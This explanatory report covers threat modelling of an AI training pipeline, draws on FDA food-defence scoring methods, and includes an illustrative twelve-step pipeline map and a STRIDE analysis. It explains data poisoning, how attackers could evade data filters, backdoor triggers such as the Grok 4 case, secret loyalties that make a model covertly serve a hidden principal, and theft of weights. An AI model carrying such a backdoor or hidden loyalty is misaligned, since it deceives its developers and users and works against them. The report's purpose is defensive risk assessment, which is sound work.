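# Threat modelling of tampering and theft across the AI training pipeline

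## What can be corrupted or stolen when a model is trained

To build a large AI model, a developer collects text, cleans it, trains the model on it, corrects the result, saves it and copies it to the machines that serve users. At many of these steps, an attacker can change the model so that it works badly or serves someone else's purposes, or steal the model along with the data and know-how behind it. Threat modelling is the practice of working out beforehand where an attacker would have the most success. Security costs money and slows researchers down, so a developer can't guard every step equally well and has to decide which to protect first.

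### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into data collection, pre-training, post-training, integration into a product, deployment, and later monitoring and updates. In practice the stages overlap and repeat, and different companies sometimes carry out different ones. Most leading developers publish little about how they do this, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the US non-profit Allen Institute for AI, describes a family of language models down to the individual training documents. The largest has 32 billion weights, so it is small beside commercial models, but it went through the same broad stages.

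The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software removed spam, adult sites, pages of unsuitable length and text in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact and near copies left 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original total. No staff could read a meaningful share of that, so programs sorted the pages. The team trained one of these programs, a small classifier, on samples of good and bad writing so that it could score each page for quality. The highest-scoring pages could enter the training mix up to seven times.

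The next step is pre-training, the first and largest phase. The model processes the text as tokens, fragments of about a word each, and predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The weights are numbers that set how strongly the model's internal units act on one another. They determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them can run it. Pre-training for the 32-billion-weight Olmo model covered about 5.5 trillion tokens. Together with two short follow-on phases, it took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips. The largest commercial runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

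Pre-training produces a base model, which is broadly informed but not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. People or other models write examples of good answers, the model learns from pairs of answers which of the two is better, and automatic rewards reinforce solutions that a program can check, such as a correct sum or working code. For Olmo, this took about nine days. Post-training uses far less material than pre-training, but it shapes much of what users notice.

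During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights. Checkpoints let a run resume after a crash and let the team compare versions. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, repeated their post-training stages with different settings and tested the results before choosing. A checkpoint from late in the process is already a working model. Finally, the developer copies the chosen weights to the servers that answer users. At two bytes per weight, the 32-billion-weight model takes up about 64 gigabytes, while the cleaned web text, its main raw material, takes up 36.5 terabytes. The weights are more than 500 times smaller than that text, which makes them easier to steal.

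### An opponent who chooses

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attacking and the defending side of a piece of data, a machine or an environment. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) reduces the work to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did that well enough.

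"Go wrong" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary engineering. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, excludes failures that occur without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. Teams can estimate how often accidents happen and plan for them. The Olmo team lost at least a day of its final reinforcement-learning runs to unstable machines, and a team that has done several such runs can allow time for this in the next one. An attacker, unlike an accident, can choose the worst moment to strike and adapt to the repair.

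An attacker can get past a data filter by publishing more bad documents and by adapting them to the filter. Suppose a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 bad documents. That works well against bad data that arrives by chance, and last year's leakage is a fair guide to next year's. But an attacker who needs a certain amount to get through can publish a thousand times as much. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies this calculation to a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. Using the amount of bad data that sufficed in a published experiment, it finds that the attacker would have to supply about 0.0003% of the corpus. Even this overstates the attacker's task, since it assumes that the attacker's documents are no better than average at evading the filter. A competent attacker would study the filter, write documents that it misses,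 and try something else once the developer had fixed the gap.

A year without a known attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, because perhaps nobody tried or nobody noticed. The developer cannot rely on proof either. Vassilev and colleagues point out that cryptographers can often prove a system secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms. Engineers adopt defences for those algorithms because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

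### Taking a copy and changing the original

Information security has long sorted harms into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity that data and systems stay as their owners intended, and availability that a service runs when people need it. Someone who steals the weights, the training data or the developer's methods breaches confidentiality, but the developer's own copy keeps working as before. Tampering is a loss of integrity, in which someone secretly alters the data, the training process or the weights. The attacker does not need to take anything, and the developer may then ship the altered model to its customers.

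Poisoning is the most common form of tampering in the research literature. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker gains direct control of the model's parameters. "Poisoning" on its own usually means data poisoning. Poisoning can produce a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a certain trigger, such as a rare phrase, appears in the input.

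In a shorter solo essay, Banerjee gives an example from a product in public use. xAI's model Grok 4 had trained on posts from the social network X that were full of jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safety rules, by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. As a result, a prompt containing little more than the researcher's name could switch off the model's safeguards. Banerjee does not regard this as a deliberate attack. If that is right, public text installed a working trigger in a commercial model by accident, and an attacker who set out to do the same would be better placed to succeed.

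Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering by what the attacker wants. Model sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable, or more expensive to run. Model subversion makes it serve the attacker. They expect sabotage to be fairly easy to detect because scores on standard tests will fall. Banerjee is a little less confident in the essay, noting that an attack might harm performance in real work without lowering test scores, and that a developer who does see a drop may struggle to find its cause.

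Sabotage does not fit neatly under the older headings. In NIST's scheme, poisoning that ruins a model for its users can count as an attack on availability, because they lose a service they can rely on. Banerjee and Aarne put it under integrity, because someone has altered the model. Integrity is the more useful heading for finding weak steps in training, because an attacker can sabotage or subvert a model through the same openings in the data.

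Systematic bias is among the milder forms of subversion. A model might, for instance, favour one government's account of events whatever the question. Evaluators can find such a bias by asking enough questions about sensitive topics, because it appears repeatedly in the answers. Removing it is harder, because few developers could trace it to particular texts among trillions of tokens, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

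Backdoors rank higher because they can stay inactive through every test and activate only in use. Banerjee describes a limit on their danger, however. A trigger that fires in many situations, such as in all American software projects, does wide damage but will probably fire during testing too. A trigger made of one obscure string is easy to hide but affects only the few places where the string occurs. An attacker therefore has to trade reach against secrecy. This is less of a problem for an attacker who can plant the string in a chosen target, or who wants only a private password to an unrestricted model.

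Secret loyalties are at the top. These are undisclosed dispositions that someone has deliberately put into a model to advance one actor's interests. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from the research organisation Forethought, places backdoors and loyalties on the same two scales. One runs from a narrow trigger to continuous judgement of the situation, and the other from a single fixed action to whatever action the model judges best. A simple backdoor is at the low end of both scales, and a full secret loyalty is at the high end. A full secret loyalty needs no password because the model itself detects when it can help its hidden principal.

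According to Banerjee and Aarne, the same method of poisoning that produces a crude bias in a model today could produce something much more resourceful in a more capable successor. They judged that current models could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf. Simpler secret loyalties have already been demonstrated. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference, reports proof-of-concept loyalties in open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and tests of outward behaviour fail to detect these loyalties.

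How serious the full version of the attack is depends on two assumptions, which Banerjee states explicitly and holds with only moderate confidence. The first is that training can reliably instil a chosen disposition, and the second is that outsiders will find it hard to prove the disposition is there. If training is too imprecise, the attacker gets an erratic agent whose behaviour may reveal the attack. The developer can check for the disposition before release if inspection methods improve enough to prove it is there.

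### Has tampering had less attention than theft?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity is neglected compared with availability and confidentiality. Companies already have a reason to protect availability, they say, because an outage loses revenue the same day. Confidentiality at least has a framework, from work by the US research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity that maps the threats, defines levels of security and gives concrete guidance.

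Tampering with training data has received more attention in research than in practice. Poisoning attacks date back to at least 2006, when they targeted software for recognising computer worms, and NIST's catalogue covers a large literature on them. In practice, a developer can look up how well it should protect its weights against a given class of attacker, but mostly cannot find equivalent guidance for its training data. Market pressure to prevent tampering is also weaker than pressure to prevent outages, since a well-made backdoor doesn't hurt the developer's business until somebody discovers it.

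### Why one assessment should cover both

Theft and tampering are better modelled together, because separate exercises would keep covering the same people and machines. Banerjee and Aarne observe that even junior researchers who work on training have hands-on access to the data, the pipeline and the weights. An outsider who steals such a researcher's login gets the same access and can decide afterwards what to do with it.

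Tampering and theft can also enable each other. Banerjee and Aarne open with an invented scenario in which foreign operatives break into a developer, work out how its data filters behave, and then fill public code repositories with text designed to pass them. The scenario's central premise, that stolen information can help an attacker tamper with training, is sound. Vassilev and colleagues note that access to data, code or parameters can make an attack much stronger even when the attacker cannot modify any of them.

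Tampering can also enable theft. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which a small change to standard training software manipulates the weights so that the attacker can later recover training data from the model. The model still performs normally, so a team watching only for stolen files or odd behaviour would miss the tampering. *PriMod4AI* (2026), a method for listing privacy threats across the life of an AI system, already lists label tampering and poisoning alongside the theft of datasets and weights.

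Tampering and theft also share many defences. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, finds that most measures against hidden loyalties, such as sound information security and logs that nobody can alter, match those already proposed for guarding weights or for controlling AI systems in use. But some defences conflict. To make tampering traceable, Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to store snapshots throughout training and to keep spare copies of the data in several places. Every extra snapshot is another set of weights that could be stolen, so somebody has to weigh both risks when deciding how many to keep.

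The risks of tampering and theft need not peak at the same step. Anyone can publish a web page, so the public web is wide open to tampering, but it holds almost nothing to steal. The reverse is nearly true of the servers that run the finished model, which are an obvious target for theft because they hold the weights in usable form. An attacker could also swap in a doctored model there, but the developer can catch the swap by regularly comparing a digital fingerprint of the running weights with the approved one. Banerjee and Aarne add that this check is much harder during training, when the weights change constantly and there is no fixed reference.

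The risks of theft and tampering differ most for a fully open model such as Olmo 3. Its developers release the weights, the data and every intermediate checkpoint, so a thief has almost nothing to gain, but someone who corrupted its training data could do as much harm as at any secretive company. Each step therefore needs separate scores for theft and tampering, because an average would hide the steps where one risk is severe and the other negligible.

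## How food makers find the steps most open to deliberate contamination

Since July 2019, large food factories that sell to the United States have had to assess their production step by step, work out where someone could deliberately contaminate the food on a large scale, and protect those places. The method comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees almost 80% of the country's food supply. The method covers tampering but has no score for theft.

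Food makers separate food safety, which deals with unintended contamination such as bacteria from a badly cleaned machine, from food defence, which deals with people who mean to do harm. The usual approach to food safety, called hazard analysis and critical control point (HACCP), is to identify the likely hazards and control them at chosen steps. According to the FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2019), a control designed for familiar hazards may not stop an attacker, who can also contaminate the food at a later step, after the control has been applied.

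The US rule on deliberate food contamination covers attacks meant to cause wide-scale harm to public health, which the agency ranks as the highest risk. It is not aimed at a supplier who dilutes an ingredient for profit or an angry employee who wants to embarrass the company, though the agency expects the same protections to make other attacks harder too. Because the scoring reflects this aim, a step where an attacker could harm only a few people may get no special protection, however easy the attack would be.

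### From choosing targets to protecting them

The method began as a military tool for choosing what to attack, called CARVER. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government adapted it to look for weak points in food and agriculture. FDA's *Vulnerability Assessments of Food Systems*, a report on work done between 2009 and 2012, gives the meaning of each letter:

- Criticality: how much an attack would harm public health and the economy.
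- Accessibility: how easily an attacker could reach the target and get away again.
- Recuperability: how well the system could recover.
- Vulnerability: how easily the attacker could carry out the attack.
- Effect: the direct loss, measured in lost production.
- Recognizability: how easily an attacker could identify the target.

The food version adds a seventh factor, Shock, for the combined health, economic and psychological impact. Hence the name CARVER + Shock.

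Between 2005 and 2008, the agency and other parts of the government worked with food makers to assess 36 products, processes and commodities. Another 34 assessments were completed by early 2012, 18 of them on products new to the programme and 16 to update earlier work. Participants started from a generic flow diagram for the industry, agreed on an attack scenario and discussed each step in turn.

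The updates concentrated on criticality, accessibility and vulnerability. The other four factors had hardly changed since the original assessments, because they depended more on the industry as a whole than on any one factory. For example, a new lock makes a tank less accessible but does not help the industry recover from an attack. The participants worked without the earlier scores, which were in a classified report and might also have biased them.

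FDA's final rule on intentional adulteration (2016) made much the same three factors law. Under 21 CFR 121.130, food facilities must evaluate every step for the potential impact on public health, the degree of physical access to the product, and an attacker's ability to contaminate it successfully. They must also consider an attacker inside the company and write down why each step does or does not need its own protection. The rule covers foreign factories that supply the US market, but exempts very small businesses, animal food and most storage other than in liquid tanks.

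The scales and thresholds come from the 2019 guidance. The rule does not prescribe a scoring method, so a factory may use another one if it covers the same three elements.

### Describing the factory before scoring it

FDA recommends assembling a team, describing the product, drawing a flow diagram and describing every step on it before anyone assigns a score. The team should include people who know the daily work, from departments such as quality control, maintenance, cleaning and security. A security manager may not know, for example, which lids the operators open during a shift. Outside experts can fill gaps in the team's knowledge.

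The product description lists the foods the assessment covers. A factory that makes strawberry, raspberry and blueberry yogurt in the same way can treat them as one product. The flow diagram then follows the food from the arrival of ingredients to the loading of finished goods. It leaves out business processes that do not involve the food, such as handling the post or hiring staff.

The step descriptions contain most of the information the team will need for scoring. For example, a surge tank controls the flow of raw juice into a pasteuriser. It can hold 200 gallons but usually holds 130 to 150, and the juice stays in it for about 8 to 10 minutes. The tank has a lid on top, which workers rarely open during production, and they clean the tank once a week. The team can use the volume to estimate how many people an attack could reach, and can identify the lid as a way an attacker might get in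 and a part that may need protection.

### Three scores for each step

Under the FDA scheme, the team scores each step 1, 3, 5, 8 or 10 for impact, access and ability to contaminate. The gap between 5 and 8 is larger than the others to help separate the seriously vulnerable steps from the rest.

| Score | Impact (servings at risk) | Physical access | Ability to contaminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | More than 10,000 | Open food within easy reach | Easy, and detection is highly unlikely |
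| 8 | 1,001 to 10,000 | Reachable without tools, perhaps by opening a lid | Fairly easy, and detection is unlikely |
| 5 | 100 to 1,000 | Partly obstructed | Somewhat difficult, with a moderate risk of detection |
| 3 | 1 to 99 | Hard to reach, for example without special tools | Difficult, and detection is highly likely |
| 1 | None | Out of reach | Extremely difficult or impossible |

The simplest way to estimate impact is to count the servings an attack could affect. For a tank, this is the volume divided by the size of a serving. A 50,000-gallon tank holds 800,000 one-cup servings, so it scores 10.

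Where food flows past continuously, the number of servings at risk depends on the team's estimate of how long an attacker could stay there unnoticed. Suppose a granular product passes an open point at 1,000 pounds a minute, and the team estimates that nobody could interfere with it for more than 2 minutes before a colleague noticed. That puts 2,000 pounds, or 32,000 ounces, at risk, which is 8,000 servings of 4 ounces and scores 8. If the attacker had 3 minutes, the figure would be 12,000 servings and the score would be 10.

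To estimate how many servings an ingredient could reach, the team divides its volume by the amount in one finished serving. If an 8-ounce glass of juice contains 0.8 ounces of concentrate, a gallon of concentrate ends up in ten times as many glasses as a gallon of finished juice. A fairly small container of concentrate can therefore score as high as a large tank of juice.

The score can also depend on whether the team counts servings or people. A cereal maker that toasts 1,000 pounds at a time has 16,000 one-ounce servings at risk, which scores 10. But if the cereal goes into 24-ounce boxes and a household of three shares each box, the batch reaches only about 2,000 people, and the score drops to 8. The guidance allows such adjustments, but recommends them only where the factory has enough information to support them.

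Access is usually the easiest element to judge, and the agency suggests starting there. Open trays that anyone can touch score 10. A container with an unlocked lid is more likely to score 8, and a sealed system that nobody can enter scores 1.

The score for ability to contaminate assumes that the attacker has already reached the food. The team considers whether the attacker could finish unnoticed and whether the contamination would spread. The score is higher when fewer workers are nearby. Mixing also raises it, because it spreads the contaminant through the food. Washing or screening later in the process may lower it, so the team has to check those later steps before scoring this one.

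### Assuming that the attacker works there

The rule requires teams to consider an inside attacker because FDA sees insiders as the highest risk. FDA cites, among other cases, a foiled plot in the United Kingdom that involved an employee at a food factory. Teams should assume that the attacker has legitimate access, understands the basics of the plant, has the means to contaminate the food and intends to harm many people. The attacker could be an employee, a contractor, a delivery driver or an authorised visitor. If the team leaves insiders out, the scores for all three elements are likely to be too low.

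The team has to assume that the attacker could be the person who runs the step. A locked room does not protect the food from someone with a key, and supervision does not help if the supervisor is the attacker. The team also has to consider everyone else who passes through, such as pest-control contractors in a receiving bay.

Assessors may find it hard to suspect trusted colleagues. In one of the agency's worked examples, the fictional team says the senior technicians who prepare minor ingredients are extremely unlikely to be attackers. It still gives the step an 8 for ability to contaminate, mainly because the technicians are often away and other people can enter the room. The team's view of the technicians fits poorly with the instruction to suspect the worker at the step, and a team that relied more heavily on such a view could score the step too low.

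Assessors may lower a step's score only for what the guidance calls inherent characteristics, which are features that the step needs to run properly and that the factory cannot easily change. For example, a pressurised pipe has to be closed to work, which keeps people away from the liquid. Other examples are machines that shut down when anyone opens a safety panel and steps that need two workers to act together.

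Other security measures do not count. A rule that keeps drivers out of the production area may be sensible, but the line runs just as well when nobody enforces it. Similarly, a worker can forget to check the seal on a tanker lorry and still unload the lorry.

This distinction keeps a vulnerable step on the list even when a protection is in place. If a seal could lower the score, the unloading step might drop off the list, and the rule would no longer require the factory to make sure workers kept checking seals. The original weakness could then return without anyone revising the assessment.

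### Deciding which steps need protection

A step that scores 1 on any element needs no protection of its own, whatever its other scores, because an attack needs some impact, access and chance of success, and a 1 means that one of these is missing. In an FDA example about a fictional maker of breaded morsels, the arrival of bulk dry ingredients scores 10 for impact and 8 for access. But it scores 1 for chance of success, because nobody could realistically contaminate enough of the delivery to cause wide-scale harm.

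For the remaining steps, the team adds up the three scores and ranks the totals. A total of 26 or more indicates a significant vulnerability, one that an attacker could exploit to cause wide-scale harm. The step is then an actionable process step and must have its own protection. A total of 13 or less indicates no significant vulnerability. For totals from 14 to 25, the team must judge in writing whether the vulnerability is significant.

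Few combinations of scores meet either threshold. With only 3, 5, 8 and 10 left to choose from, a step reaches 26 only if every element scores at least 8 and at least one scores 10. It stays at 13 or below only if no element scores above 5 and at least one scores 3. Of the 64 possible combinations of the three scores, seven reach 26, seven stay at 13 or below, and the other 50 need judgement.

In practice, far fewer steps may fall in the middle. Of the 27 steps on the breaded-morsel line, ten drop out because of a score of 1, nine have totals of 13 or less, and four are actionable because their totals reach 26. The team has to judge only the remaining four. It marks the two that score 24 as actionable, but not the two that score 18 and 16. That makes six actionable steps, or 22% of the line, with a clear gap between 24 and 18. The agency says such a gap is common and that the group above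 it usually includes about the top 20 to 25% of steps, though this is less reliable for a factory with few steps.

The total score does not decide the middle cases. For example, the guidance describes two steps in the same factory that both total 18. One scores 8 for impact, 5 for access and 5 for ability to contaminate. The factory may well treat it as actionable, because an attack could affect many people and the other two scores are moderately high. The other step scores 5, 10 and 3, in the same order. Anyone can reach the food, but the impact score is at the bottom of its band, nothing mixes the food, and many workers are watching. The factory might reasonably decide that this step does not need its own protection.

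Two steps that each total 21 differ in the same way. One is a row of open cans waiting for their lids, which scores 3 for impact, 10 for access and 8 for ability to contaminate. The factory leaves this step off the list because the cans, though an easy target, are too few for wide-scale harm. The other step scores 8, 5 and 8 and goes on the list. In both pairs, the step with the larger impact gets protection. The written judgement therefore gives impact more weight than a plain sum would, which fits a rule about wide-scale harm.

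But the same guidance says that a step with a moderate impact, meaning 100 to 1,000 servings at risk, may still be actionable if an insider can reach the food and the attack is moderately easy. In the morsel factory, the weighing step roughly fits, with scores of 5, 8 and 5. The team still rejects it, because the amount of food is at the bottom of the range and nothing mixes the food. Another team could reach a different conclusion from the same scores.

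The rule requires a written explanation for every step, including those the team rejects, even if it finds no actionable steps. A reviewer can then see whether the team left a step out because it judged the risk low or because it never considered the problem. The finished document lists the factory's weak points, so the agency encourages companies to guard it.

### A shortcut through four kinds of activity

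Scoring every step takes time and expertise, so FDA also offers a quicker method. It analysed more than 50 CARVER + Shock assessments and found four kinds of activity that consistently ranked as most vulnerable, whatever the food:

- receiving or loading liquids in bulk;
- storing and handling liquids;
- handling secondary ingredients, such as spices, additives and other minor ingredients;
- mixing and similar work, such as grinding or coating.

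At these steps, people can usually get at the food, and the process tends to spread a contaminant through much of it. Workers who unload a tanker have to open hatches and attach hoses, and the liquid sloshes as it moves. A secondary ingredient goes into a much larger volume of food. Sealed jugs and drums do not count as bulk liquid, however many arrive, because the liquid stays in separate containers.

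The team compares each step with the four descriptions, and the steps that fit at least one are the actionable ones. The team does not need to score impact, access and ability to contaminate separately, because the earlier assessments already took them into account.

The agency applies this method to smooth peanut butter. The production line has 18 steps, from receiving packaging to shipping jars, and three of them qualify. Grinding and mixing fit the mixing category. The storage of sugar, oil and salt also qualifies, because workers may return partly used containers to the shelf open. It would not qualify if they stored only sealed containers. Roasting does not qualify, because this roaster, unlike some, does not stir its contents, and nobody can reach inside it. These judgements depend on details that the team recorded in the step descriptions.

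The shortcut can select too many steps. A closed mixer fits the mixing category even if nobody can open it during production. Factories can therefore use a hybrid method, starting with the four activities and then scoring any step that seems doubtful. In an example about a fictional energy bar, five of 15 steps fit the categories, and the team looks again at two that handle syrup. One is a fully enclosed mixer, which the team removes because it scores 1 for access. The other is a cooling tank with scores of 5, 3 and 3, a total of 11, so the team removes it too, leaving three steps.

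The shortcut can also miss vulnerable steps, because any step outside the four categories is automatically counted as safe. The less a process resembles those in the original assessments, the less reliable the shortcut is. FDA's 2013 proposed rule wrote the four categories into the regulation, with the option for a factory to do its own assessment instead. After public comments, FDA replaced the categories with the three elements, though companies may still use the shortcut.

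### The British version covers more motives

Britain's main equivalent is threat assessment critical control points (TACCP), a name modelled on the older HACCP. The British Standards Institution (BSI) sets it out in PAS 96, a guide first published in 2008. According to BSI's *Guide to protecting and defending food and drink from deliberate attack* (2017), TACCP assesses vulnerability to fraud, cyber-crime, ideologically motivated individuals and other insider threats. The US rule leaves out fraud and focuses on attacks meant to hurt large numbers of people.

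Food companies often use TACCP alongside vulnerability assessment critical control points (VACCP), which mainly covers fraud for profit, such as selling a cheap oil as an expensive one. Separating the two makes sense because a fraudster usually wants customers to keep buying the product, and so looks for different weaknesses than someone who wants to make them ill.

PAS 96 is also more current than the US guidance. BSI's *Food defence* (2026) is a full revision that keeps TACCP and collects its question prompts and checklists in one annex. BSI's announcement, *New guidance helps food and drink sector boost resilience to cyber threats* (2026), puts more emphasis on attacks through connected systems and automated production. The physical-access scale in the US guidance suits these attacks less well, because someone who takes over a machine's controls may never need to touch the food.

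### A binding rule with unfinished guidance

The US scoring guidance is still a draft. Congress wanted guidance on intentional adulteration by January 2012, but FDA did not issue the current draft until March 2019. *Food Safety* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the draft still had incomplete chapters. In July 2026, officials told GAO they were working towards a final version and a timetable for it. Both the 2019 document and a February 2020 supplement are marked as drafts in an FDA guidance list with entries up to August 2026. The rule is binding, so factories have had to carry out assessments for years without final advice on how to do them.

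There is also little evidence on whether the assessments prevent attacks. The intentional adulteration rule is one of nine that the agency issued under a 2011 food safety law. GAO found that the agency had not tracked companies' compliance with this rule, though it had for three of the others, and had not evaluated the results of any of the nine. Prevented attacks would be hard to count even in a good evaluation, because mass poisonings of the food supply are rare.

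When FDA issued the rule, it estimated the cost at $280 million to $490 million a year but did not put a figure on the benefits. Instead, it calculated how many attacks the rule would have to prevent to justify that cost. For attacks like those the United States had already experienced, the rule would have to prevent 28 to 48 a year, counting only the costs to producers. For a terrorist attack that killed thousands, it would have to prevent one every 270 to 460 years. The case for the rule therefore depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is, which the break-even calculation does not estimate.

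In its report on the 2009 to 2012 assessments, FDA called manual CARVER + Shock scoring subjective and said that it needed a moderator. Manual scoring usually took a group a day or more. FDA also tested software that calculated scores from one person's answers to a questionnaire, which took three to five hours. The two versions produced consistent results, and FDA concluded that the software was a workable alternative. This is some evidence that the method is repeatable, but both versions use the same factors, so their agreement does not show that attackers would choose the highest-scoring steps.

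## Drawing the map of a training pipeline

An AI developer needs the same kind of map as a food maker, but data is harder to track than food. Unlike flour moved from a silo to a mixer, a dataset sent from one server to another usually remains on the first server too.

### Twelve steps at an imaginary developer

From here on, the worked example is an imaginary company with 600 staff that is training a model with one trillion parameters (also called weights). At 2 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. All details of the company are illustrative, including this division of its work into twelve steps.

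| Step | What goes in and comes out | Who can change it | Where copies remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Web collection | Public pages in, raw text out | Anyone who publishes a page; the collection team | Raw archive |
| 2. Bought and licensed data | Suppliers' files in, internal copies out | Suppliers, and whoever supplies them | Suppliers' systems, delivery folders |
| 3. Filtering code | Raw text in, accepted text out | Data engineers; authors of outside libraries | Code repository, store of rejected text |
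| 4. Outside labelling | Model answers in, ratings and sample answers out | The labelling company and its subcontractors | Labelling platform |
| 5. Synthetic data from an earlier model | Prompts in, new training text out | Prompt writers; anyone who could alter the earlier model | Generation servers, which also hold the earlier model |
| 6. Mixing the data | Accepted, bought and synthetic text in, final training set out | Data engineers | Old and experimental mixes |
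| 7. Training code and libraries | Own code and outside packages in, training software out | Engineers; package authors | Laptops, build servers |
| 8. Pre-training run | Training set and software in, base model out | Training team; administrators of the machines | Temporary checkpoints |
| 9. Post-training run | Base model, ratings and rewards in, assistant out | Post-training researchers | Dozens of trial versions |
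| 10. Checkpoint storage | Checkpoints in and out | Storage administrators; the training software | Backups |
| 11. Evaluation and release approval | Checkpoints and tests in, scores and a decision out | Evaluators; outside testers | Evaluation machines |
| 12. Copying weights to servers | Approved checkpoint in, working copies out | Deployment software; server administrators | Every server |

The steps loop back, because the earlier model that writes the synthetic data came out of the same pipeline a year before. Any tampering with that model then could pass into the new one. Filtering code and training libraries contain no training data, but anyone who edits them can affect everything that passes through them.

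### What to record at each step

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends writing down what the system is for, which roles people and outside systems play in it, and what data it processes and stores before drawing a diagram. For each step, the team then records what enters and leaves, who and what can read or change it, where copies remain, what the logs capture, and where the company starts to rely on somebody else.

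Read access and write access need separate entries, since theft requires only read access. The entries must also cover programs. At the imaginary developer, the training software saves checkpoints under its own account, so anyone who can edit that software can use the account's permissions, even if they aren't listed as having access to storage.

Outside labelling is a good example of what a full record can reveal. The developer sends pairs of model answers to a contractor, whose workers read the unreleased answers and the judging instructions, then mark the better answer in each pair. Each worker can change only their own ratings, but a supervisor can change everyone's. Copies stay on the contractor's platform after the job ends. The contractor logs who gave each rating but returns only the ratings, so the developer couldn't tell whether a suspicious cluster of ratings came from one person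 or fifty. The developer loads the returned file without checking a sample, and from then on it relies on the contractor.

Security engineers usually draw such a system as a data-flow diagram, which shows processes, data stores, the flows between them, and external entities such as users and suppliers. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* describes how the company added trust boundaries, dotted lines that separate parties or programs with different privileges. Microsoft's *Visualize risk* turns the diagram into a table with a row for each flow. Each row records the flow's two ends, whether it crosses a boundary, and what it carries, including any passwords or session tokens.

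Vassilev and colleagues explain that a public dataset may be only a list of labels and links to files on other people's servers, and that usually no single organisation controls all the data behind a large model. For such a dataset, the map should show the developer fetching files from many strangers, any of whom could have changed their file since the publisher made the list. A single arrow from the publisher would put the boundary in the wrong place and misrepresent the risk.

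No one employee knows all of this. *SecMLOps* (2026) describes an example based on pedestrian-detection software, in which a security engineer led the session, an architect mapped the data flows and a data scientist pointed out weaknesses specific to machine learning. The imaginary developer would also want someone who runs the training machines and someone from purchasing, who may be the only person to have read the suppliers' contracts.

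nocomplexity's *STRIDE Threat Model* gives some quick checks for a finished diagram. Every store should have at least one input and one output, and only processes should read from it or write to it. If the drawing shows a folder of weights with no arrow leading in, somebody has left out the job that put them there. The same guide suggests merging similar elements inside one boundary to keep the drawing simple. That is poor advice for weights, because twenty evaluation machines drawn as one box look like one copy of the model when there may be twenty, or 40 terabytes in all.

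A food-style flow diagram is weaker than a data-flow diagram in two respects. It omits people who can view the product but not change it, because viewing food does no harm. It also omits anything that never touches the product, which at an AI developer would include the system that issues staff logins. Whoever controls that system can open every data store on the map. The food diagram does have numbered steps with quantities attached, which workers can check against their daily work and which are later scored. A developer can keep those steps as the rows of its assessment and use the data-flow diagram to find the connections between them.

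### Asking six questions of every element

A map shows where things are but does not list what could go wrong. The most common method for that is STRIDE, also from Microsoft, which takes its name from six kinds of threat. Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool* gives short definitions of them, and the step that copies weights to servers illustrates each:

- Spoofing is pretending to be someone or something else. A rogue machine might pose as one of the company's servers and receive the weights.
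- Tampering is changing data without authorisation, for example by altering the weights on the way.
- Repudiation is denying responsibility for an action. If several administrators share a login, each can deny having made an extra copy.
- Information disclosure is seeing data without permission, such as by reading the weights from a server's disk.
- Denial of service is overwhelming a system, which could delay a release.
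- Elevation of privilege is having permissions one shouldn't have. A junior account might gain the right to approve a checkpoint.

STRIDE covers both theft and tampering, and using it makes the team examine dull parts of the system that nobody would otherwise discuss. But two of its definitions fit a training pipeline badly if taken literally. A poisoned web page doesn't meet the definition of tampering, which requires an unauthorised change to data, because its owner is entitled to publish it and the developer's software is entitled to collect it. An inside attacker may not meet the definition of elevation of privilege, because their job may already give them the permissions they need.

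*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts the six categories to AI. Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, and repudiation becomes the loss of provenance, so that nobody can trace an output back to its source. These changes help with the web page. But information disclosure becomes model inversion, which means recovering training data by querying the model. A team that relied on that entry alone would not be prompted to ask who can copy the weights file.

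Their scoring has a similar gap. They multiply likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5, and give weight poisoning as an example of likelihood 1 because it takes significant resources and has no public tools. Even with the highest impact score, the product is 5, which is low on their scale. That rating is a poor fit for a developer with dozens of staff who can already write to checkpoint storage, though it may be reasonable for a company whose attackers are all outsiders. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested the framework on a single chatbot in an isolated environment and acknowledge that its scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement.

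Other AI-aware methods also miss threats. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three of them to a small firm's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The system's diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows. They compared the results with a list of ten risks for language-model applications published by OWASP, a software-security organisation. All three methods found data and model poisoning, but none found supply-chain weaknesses.

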